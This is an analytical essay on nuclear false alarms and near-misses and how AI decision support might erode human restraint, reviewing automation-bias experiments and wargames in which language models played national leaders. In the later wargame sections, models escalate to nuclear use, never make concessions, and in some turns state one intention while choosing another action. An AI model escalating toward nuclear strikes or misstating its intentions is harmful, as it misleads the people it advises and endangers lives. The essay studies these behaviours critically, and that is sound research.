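When the story reached a wide audience at a conference in Havana in 2002, the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, which reported the remark, added that an attack would almost certainly have brought annihilating retaliation, but that goes further than the evidence. The torpedo crew would have had to load and fire the weapon, perhaps after other officers had agreed, and President Kennedy might then have responded to the loss of some warships at sea with something well short of annihilation.

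But the question is whether friction prevented nuclear *use*, and firing the torpedo would have been nuclear use. A few frightened men aboard the submarine could have fired it without radar confirmation, and the General Staff could not have stepped in. Of these episodes, B-59 best supports the claim that one person's restraint made the difference, but it has the least to do with warning systems.

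### Where AI advice would have touched these decisions

The episodes involve several kinds of human friction, and AI decision support would affect them very unevenly.

| Episode | What people did | What else stood in the way | Could AI advice affect this friction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Doubted a computer's verdict, using the raw picture and general knowledge | Radars, three higher command posts, the preliminary command, probably a wait for explosions | Yes, directly |
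| NORAD, 1979 | Compared a convincing display with the sensors | Senior conferences and the president | Yes, if it replaced the comparison |
| NORAD, 1980 | Noticed that displays disagreed with the sensors and with one another | Senior conferences and the president | Yes, if it tidied the data first |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Accounts conflict | The preliminary command and a separate launch order | Yes, it might have matched the rocket to Norway's notice |
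| B-59, 1962 | Talked a captain out of an order | Perhaps a consent rule, and the torpedo crew | Hardly |

Where AI could affect the friction, it might help or harm. A tool that compared NORAD's report with the direct sensor feeds would have flagged the false attack of June 1980 in seconds, before any engines started. But the officers realised the data were false partly because the Pentagon and SAC were seeing different attacks, which was one of their three reasons for doubt. Software that merged the same inputs into a single fluent paragraph with a confidence score would have hidden that discrepancy.

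Podvig argues that the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems helped keep the country safe. Operators expected malfunctions, so they treated a strange signal as one. Petrov doubted the warning partly because he distrusted his equipment, and an officer with better software would lack that reason for doubt.

AI that advises leaders about warnings would leave other kinds of human restraint unchanged. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. Because they were doubting an order from above, software that briefs leaders wouldn't change what they did, and only automation further down the chain of command could.

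Software could, however, gradually weaken the habit of waiting. If Podvig is right, the greatest barrier to a Soviet launch in 1983 was the decision to hold fire until something exploded, in which duty officers had no part. Russia's published doctrine has changed since then. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep opponents guessing and that the actual procedures haven't changed much. But a government that plans to act on reliable data needs some way to decide which data are reliable, and it would be tempting to use a machine-generated confidence figure.

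### Records without failures

None of these episodes ended in a nuclear explosion, so historians can't use them to estimate how often such episodes would. Engineers estimate a pump's failure rate by running many pumps until some break, but nuclear historians have only episodes without a failure, and they don't know how close each came to one.

A clean record does rule out very high risks, but only weakly. If each of *n* similar events has a chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 percent gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible. The NORAD figures show how much depends on which events one counts:

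| Events counted, January 1979 to June 1980 | Number | Highest plausible risk per event |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |
| Those plus conferences on possible threats, assuming no overlap | 151 | 2% |
| Those plus routine conferences | 3,854 | 0.08% |

The numbers differ by a factor of more than six hundred, though all come from the same eighteen peaceful months. Choosing among them means deciding which events are alike, and the events aren't very alike. Martin Hellman, who has tried to apply the risk methods of nuclear engineering to deterrence, explains that this is hard because a crisis can be dangerous to any degree, while a cooling pump either works or has failed.

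A longer record doesn't solve the problem. Eighty-one years without nuclear use in war would put the ceiling on annual risk at about 3.6 percent if the risk had stayed constant, which it hasn't. Even that estimate depends on someone surviving to record a failure. A single nuclear torpedo fired in the Atlantic might have left many people to record it, but an all-out exchange might have left few, so the worst outcomes are the least likely to appear in the data.

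Storytelling introduces another bias. Petrov and Arkhipov are famous because they hesitated and nothing happened. Radar checks that show no missiles get less attention, although by Podvig's account one would probably have ended the 1983 alarm without Petrov. Cases in which people made things worse also get less attention, such as Savitsky's role in the Arkhipov episode and the 1978 alarm, which began with an officer showing off.

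One case on record shows that trained people do not always notice a mistake. Of the roughly thirty Soviet command centres that received the mistaken alert order, one obeyed it, a failure rate of about 3 percent. The order only raised readiness, and crews might have looked harder at an order to fire.

The episodes also came mostly when an attack seemed unlikely. American and Soviet officers could dismiss alarms in 1979, 1980 and even 1983 partly because they expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and neither was under way. During such a crisis, the same reasoning would make an alarm more believable. An officer who thinks "they wouldn't attack out of nowhere" in peacetime may well think "it has started" when the two sides are already shooting, as Savitsky did. Peacetime false alarms are therefore weak evidence of how officers would act in a crisis, when restraint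 would matter most.

### Luck or design

People have disagreed about how to interpret these close calls since they happened. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. They judged that the system as a whole had worked because people did their jobs when the electronics failed. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter much the same, warning that another false alert might come some day but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. But GAO, the congressional audit agency, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

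The political scientist Scott Sagan set out the classic version of this dispute in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compares two theories of accidents. High reliability theory holds that organizations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they put safety first, add backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that some systems are so complex and tightly linked that small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan concluded that normal accidents theory better explained the American nuclear record, although he had expected the record to favour high reliability theory.

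According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan made two main criticisms concerning the NORAD alarms. First, the outcome might have been worse in other circumstances, such as a simultaneous Soviet missile test or more tense relations. In March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet submarine missiles fired in a training exercise had already caused one of the four threat assessment conferences. If the two events had coincided, officers checking a false report against the sensors would have found real launches. Second, officials blamed a chip or a careless employee and so avoided asking what was wrong with the organization.

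The details of June 1980 mostly support him. The false attack warning came from a message that NORAD sent to check that its warning lines worked, so a safety feature had created a new way to fail. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed wider problems with a modernization program begun in 1968 to poor management and unsuitable computers. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had written after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

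However, design deserves more credit than this suggests. SAC and the Pentagon could recognize the fault because they had been given their own feed from the sensors years earlier. The organizations also learned from the incident, though rather late. NORAD changed the format of the filler message and installed a display of its outgoing reports, and SAC told its duty officer to compare sources first. The independent sensor feed kept the fault from escalating, which is consistent with normal accidents theory, since the theory doesn't predict that every accident will be a catastrophe.

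The dispute bears on the erosion argument. If independent sensors and a willingness to wait were the main reasons these episodes ended safely, AI could take over much of the human checking with little loss, provided it left both intact. If the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty, even a slight fall in people's willingness to doubt could matter, and nobody would notice until it was too late. The evidence leans towards design for the satellite and NORAD alarms and towards luck for B-59, including the chance presence of the signals officer on the stairs.

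Petrov thought luck played a large part in the outcome. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers taught to obey, would have reported the alarm as real. He may have been right, but nobody tested how the other officers would have responded to the same warning of five launches.

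## Whether officers defer to a machine's advice

Researchers can't repeat Petrov's decision with a different officer, but they can give people a judgment to make, add advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how many follow it. Air defense crews provide evidence from combat. They have worked with highly automated systems for decades and have sometimes had only minutes to decide whether a radar track was hostile.

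### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. For example, a warning crew might report sunlight as missiles because software had classified it that way. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The crew might miss a faulty sensor, for instance, because a checking tool had flagged nothing.

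Automation bias can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The accusers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves than that the software was wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. People can do this even when they have good evidence that the machine performs better than they do. Correcting someone's automation bias doesn't necessarily make them averse to algorithms, and the same crew could make both mistakes at different times.

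### Why a reliable system can be harder to check

More capable automation usually improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. If a system is almost always right, checking it seems a waste of effort, so people check less. They also get less practice doing the task themselves. Kahn and colleagues describe this in aviation, where automation has made flying much safer but has given pilots less practice at the difficult flying they must do when the automation fails.

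Experiments support the idea that people check automation less when it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more reliable tool can still be safer when its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one tool is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 and its users catch half the errors, so 25 get through. If a better tool is wrong in only one case out of 1,000 and its users catch a tenth of its errors, fewer than one error per 1,000 cases gets through on average.

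But suppose the better tool's error rate rises to 50 in 1,000 during a crisis because the signals no longer resemble its training data. If its users trust it as much as before, they will miss 45 errors, almost twice as many as with the worse tool. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Scharre's worry that a system could gain its users' trust in peacetime and then fail in its first real crisis.

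### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become Army officers, with civilians of similar age and education. The 236 cadets completed a survey in May 2025. The 702 civilians came from an earlier survey in nine countries, and all were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or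 was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, when participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |
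| Regression estimate for following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, by both the raw rates and the regression estimates. The regression estimates, about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, better measure how often people follow a machine that is wrong, because they use only the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. The raw rates are about half as high, probably because they seem to count every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, but these adjustments probably don't explain the difference. The researchers chose right or wrong advice at random, so about half the trials should have had wrong advice. Dividing the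 cadets' 20 errors and the public's 143 by half of each group's trials gives 7.8 and 18.0 percent, almost exactly the regression estimates.

The 45 percent figure for rejecting right advice is harder to interpret. If half the advice was right, cadets "rejected" it in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89 percent, and the public did so about as often. It seems unlikely that people who got 77 percent of the practice questions right would refuse good advice that often. More likely, many had already given the right answer, and keeping it was counted as rejecting the advice.

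These counts appear to include all trials with AI advice, although the paper describes them as limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there should be about 519 trials with AI advice in total, and the paper counts 516. The measure also can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer, as the paper says. So the experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

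### How far the cadets' result reaches

The comparison has a serious problem because the public scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend the guess, so switching to an adviser's answer may be sensible even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. Cadets were better at the task and had more reason to trust their own answers. The gap between the groups remains large after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which is reassuring, but five practice questions measure skill only roughly.

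The surveys were also three years apart, with civilians answering in 2022 and cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets knew more about AI and were more skeptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing. The experiment can't show whether the cadets' skepticism comes from military education, from three more years of seeing AI make mistakes, or from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

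The study also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants gave only one answer in rounds without advice, so the researchers couldn't see whether anyone missed something because they had received no advice. The study therefore doesn't cover a crew that assumes an alarm is real because a false-alarm checker doesn't flag it.

The AI's advice was also wrong about half the time, and participants received feedback only during practice, so none of them saw it build a long record of success. The lumberjack effect concerns trust that grows through such a record. An officer who has watched a warning system work for two years may defer to it more than a cadet who started using it ten minutes ago.

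One result counts against the idea that people defer more to machines than to other people. Across right and wrong advice together, cadets switched after 6.5 percent of AI recommendations and 6.1 percent of human ones, and the public after 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. How well tested the adviser was mattered much more to cadets, who switched 8.5 percent of the time when it had extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. If officers would follow a wrong human analyst just as readily, replacing the analyst with software wouldn't in itself make them more deferential. It could still make their errors more alike if every warning centre used the same software.

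The public sample came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results followed that pattern. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

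The curve is useful as history but is weak evidence about nuclear officers. It counts all switching, including switches to right answers, so it measures reliance on AI and not automation bias alone. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve is based on few people. The respondents were also members of the public in 2022, who had far less everyday experience of AI than officers have now. Two simpler findings are probably less dated: people relied more on advice when the task was harder, and less when they had done well during practice.

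### A simulated nuclear warning

Identifying an aircraft is very different from deciding whether missiles are coming. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports an experiment much closer to Petrov's position. The experiment tested whether people would follow an AI that warned of a nuclear attack when the evidence they could read for themselves suggested otherwise.

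The 113 participants worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. They then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

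Tao divided them into three groups. One had no AI. Another saw AI risk assessments that roughly matched the outcome in each of the first four crises. The third saw the same kind of assessments, except that in one crisis the AI gave an absurdly high risk for a plainly safe situation. Participants believed they were reading the output of a language model trained on military data, but Tao had written the assessments to fit the experiment.

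In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% |
| AI with one earlier failure | 9.1% |

The AI's assessment drew on the same 25 indicators the participants had, so it gave them no new evidence of an attack. Yet far more of them launched when the AI had a clean record. The lumberjack effect would predict this pattern, which disappeared after a single visible failure. This finding is relevant to training.

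But the experiment had only 113 participants. The percentages fit 3 launches among 34 people with no AI, 11 among 35 whose AI had never failed, and 4 among 44 whose AI had failed once. If eight fewer people in the second group had launched, the first two groups would have had about the same launch rate. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between those two groups runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points, so the data support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

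Tao acknowledges other weaknesses. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and only 9 percent had any military affiliation. The findings depended on one test crisis. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, so participants may have followed the adviser because it was confident and had a good record, rather than because it was a machine. The West Point results make that explanation more plausible, since both cadets and civilians treated human and AI advice much alike.

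Petrov only had to report on an alarm, whereas Tao asked survey participants to start a hypothetical nuclear war with a click. Real leaders, with lives at stake, might be far more careful. But they would also be under more stress, with too many indicators to read for themselves and perhaps years of good experience with the system. Tao thinks the true effect could be larger or smaller than in the experiment, and the evidence doesn't show which.

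A second experiment replaced the participants with the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs per model in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had never failed, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now obsolete and the samples were small, so these rates reveal little about current systems. A more lasting concern is that a model given another model's assessment may copy its error, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

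The West Point study is stronger evidence of how future officers compare with civilians, because it was larger and included people in military training. Tao's experiment provides some evidence of how a record of success affects trust, which the West Point study didn't test. Neither study included the people who staff warning centres.

### Patriot crews trusted the software

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three crew members. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

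The board found that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and had trained its operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could kill friendly crews. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the two shootdowns at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which fits two mistakes in eleven engagements.

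Nuclear warning crews face a similar imbalance, since NORAD's crews dealt with thousands of sensor events in eighteen months and no attacks.

Having a human in the loop didn't always help. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on the misidentified aircraft. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) offers part of the explanation. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

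The Patriot case is therefore good evidence that an organization can teach its people to defer, but weaker evidence that deference alone caused the deaths. The electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft worked very poorly, and batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so a skeptical operator might have had nothing else to check. The board also warned that it often lacked the data to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

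### The Vincennes crew overlooked the software

The 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS *Vincennes* usually serves as the opposite example. Both Kahn and colleagues and *What is Human in Judgment?* state that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The Department of Defense's official report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), doesn't support that. In it, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system had accurate data on the plane's position and altitude, but people had to identify it.

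They went wrong in two stages. An operator first pointed a device that reads aircraft identification signals at Bandar Abbas, the Iranian airport the plane had just left, and kept it there for almost 90 seconds. Military aircraft also used the airport, and the device picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed the code to the airliner. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

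Then, when the plane was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, though his own display would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same information on his console, but he passed on the report without looking. He later told investigators that data didn't mean anything to him at that moment because he "reacted to people" he knew and considered reliable.

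The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airport. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects.

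The computer's data might not have saved the airliner. The investigation concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because the plane was heading for the ship, hadn't answered repeated warnings and was close enough to attack from any height.

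"Algorithm aversion" also describes what happened only loosely. People trusted one another and didn't look at the computer's data, and nobody seems to have considered it and decided to reject it. For nuclear warning, this may be more worrying than aversion, because an officer who actively distrusts a tool at least knows what it shows.

The error also reached the regional commander, who agreed to the attack but had no live data link to check what the ship told him. The Pentagon then repeated the error to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said the plane was diving outside its air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing inside it. Human reports, like machine reports, can lose their independence if everyone higher up relies on the same frightened crew.

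### When the machine is right that there is no attack

The *Vincennes* mistake could also happen in a warning centre. Software might correctly classify a signal as sunlight, and a crew that expects war might still report missiles.

Suppose an AI tool examines 1,000 false alarms, correctly classifies 950 as harmless, and mistakes the other 50 for attacks. If the crew follows wrong advice 18 percent of the time, the civilians' rate in the West Point study, it reports 9 of those 50 as attacks. If it also overrules the tool on just 2 percent of the 950 correct classifications, it reports another 19. With a tool this accurate, the crew can therefore report more false alarms by occasionally overruling correct advice than by often following wrong advice. If the tool were wrong half the time, the same rates would produce 90 false reports from following wrong advice and 10 from overruling correct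 advice.

Nobody has measured how often warning crews would overrule a correct all-clear from software. The rate is probably low in peacetime and could be much higher in a crisis. A general instruction to distrust the software might therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Crews need ways to judge whether the software is right, such as raw sensor data they can read and time to look at it.

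Having more time did not by itself help the captain of the *Vincennes*. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. The height reports reaching him were still accurate at that distance, and the false reports of a descent began while he waited.

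## What computer advisers have recommended in nuclear crises

The harm from deferring to a machine depends on what it recommends. Tao wrote the AI's advice for the launch experiment by hand, so the study shows how people respond to a recommendation to strike, but not how often a real system would make one. In the early 1980s, a Soviet computer model gave the Politburo something close to such advice. More recently, researchers have tested language models in simulated nuclear crises, with the models acting as national leaders or advisers.

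### The Soviet danger score

RYAN, the KGB program that was running when Petrov's alarm went off, combined a computer model with a worldwide search by Soviet spies for signs of an attack. Much of what is public about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The review drew on hundreds of documents, more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and sources such as Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain.

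The KGB began developing the model in the mid-1970s. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates its creation to 1979. The model measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and did not detect missiles. KGB analysts chose this measure because they assumed that the United States might attack by surprise if it gained decisive superiority. About 200 employees entered data on tens of thousands of weighted items, which reflected what Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

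All this produced a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a source whose identity is still classified, the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans.

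The model's weakness was its assumption that a lower score meant a greater danger of attack. If the Soviet economy stagnated, the score would fall and the KGB would conclude that an attack was more likely, even if nobody in Washington had changed their plans. The model's pessimism about the vulnerability of Soviet forces was reasonable, however. Simulations that American intelligence later ran to approximate the model suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required.

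The KGB's search for warning signs was biased toward finding them. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war. He made strategic military intelligence the agency's top priority and wanted instructions ready for its stations abroad by November. The staff asked for more time but didn't get it, and some officers in the field thought the haste produced badly conceived instructions. Many senior KGB specialists on the United States seriously doubted Andropov's views, but the stations still had orders to look for any indication of a coming first strike. A large military always has troops moving somewhere, so a station that has to report possible signs of war can always find some, and it has little to gain by reporting that things look normal.

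The Politburo received a monthly report from the model. The Board suspected that Politburo members gave particular weight to a numerical score because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it couldn't establish how much the score influenced their thinking.

### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Moscow sent special intelligence requests to its stations in Western countries. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, with fully armed fighters standing ready in East Germany. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw some evidence of this and did not respond. The Board thought this was correct, but that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might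 be afraid.

The extent of the danger is still disputed. American intelligence agencies concluded twice in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Their best argument was that Moscow had raised readiness only in selected air units, which would be unusual if it were preparing for a nuclear attack. The Board considered those conclusions far too confident and wrote that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". It presented its own account as a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

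Historians disagree too. Some have described Able Archer as too routine to alarm anyone, but the National Security Archive (2013) lists several elements that weren't routine, including a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. When the Archive published the Board's review, it called the review the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real, but also quoted a description of the debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

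The evidence seems fairly strong that some Soviet leaders feared an attack, but much weaker that they came close to launching one. The Board worried that Soviet doctrine favored striking first when an enemy attack looked imminent, which conflicts with Podvig's account of a leadership that planned to wait for explosions before launching. The computer's role in the November alert is unknown. RYAN shows how software can turn an assumption about an enemy into an official measurement, but it is not good evidence that a machine nearly started a war.

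### Language models as national leaders

The first well-known wargames with language models date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, and nobody could find a predictable pattern in the timing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the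 models could be more aggressive than the experts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported a more elaborate simulation. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

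In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. When a model chose a nuclear option, including a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced that choice with an option one to three steps more extreme. The program disclosed the accident only to the side that had it.

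| Share of a model's games in which it reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model has 14 games in this table, counting both sides when it played itself, so Gemini's 7 percent is one game and GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two. The row for tactical use overstates how often models used nuclear weapons, because the scale places a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. A model that only made the threat is therefore counted in that row.

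Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of an accident. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is one step below strategic nuclear war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident escalated its choice by three steps.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2 and little on the other models. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the side holding more territory at a deadline of 12 to 20 turns would win. All but one of these twelve games ended in an outright victory, and half ended well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one game out of six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all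 eight games and won six. In a contest over rare-earth deposits, it was behind on the last turn and launched a limited nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them about national survival, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline. The rare-earth game suggests that the deadline itself mattered, since only minerals were at stake. This is worrying for decision support, because a model could seem restrained in a peacetime test without a time limit and then give quite different advice to a president with six minutes left.

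In about 650 choices, the models never made a concession, although eight of their 30 options were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose, returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices.

### What the rules rewarded

Some of this behavior probably comes from the rules of Payne's game. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got nothing in return, because the rules had no way for both sides to gain from a deal. In real crises, both sides can gain from one. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban Missile Crisis partly by trading Soviet missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey.

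The rules also favored crossing the nuclear threshold. The game counted a threat to destroy cities as a much weaker move until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and in full after that. A side could even gain from choosing strategic nuclear war, since the game treated it as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. The models didn't receive the numbers assigned to the options, but they received the results of every earlier turn and could learn what worked.

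Payne's instructions also gave the models reasons to escalate. One scenario warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down. Another stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne also gave the models personalities to play, and one of the two leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. When Gemini wrote that its unpredictable reputation was a tool, it was partly describing this assigned role.

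Payne has a reasonable answer to some of this. The rules and roles can't fully explain the results, because different models behaved very differently under the same ones. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Claude began one game in the first-strike scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, reasoning that the intelligence about an enemy attack might be wrong. This at least resembles Petrov's doubt, though Claude later escalated and won. The differences between models are therefore better evidence about the models than the overall amount of nuclear use is, since different rules might have greatly reduced that amount.

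Peters wants AI to forecast how an opponent would react, so the models' predictions of each other also matter. Depending on the model, 51 to 66 percent of predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move on Payne's 1,000-point scale, and 6 to 11 percent were at least 200 points too low. Some of the worst misses came just before a deadline. Gemini twice noted that GPT-5.2 might be hiding preparations for a major strike, or had a habit of saying one thing and doing another, but both times it predicted a milder move than the one that followed. A forecasting tool with this pattern would do well in most tests but underestimate the opponent when a leader most needed an accurate forecast.

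### Language models as advisers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models for advice. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI systems. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that needed advice and adding or removing alarming sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

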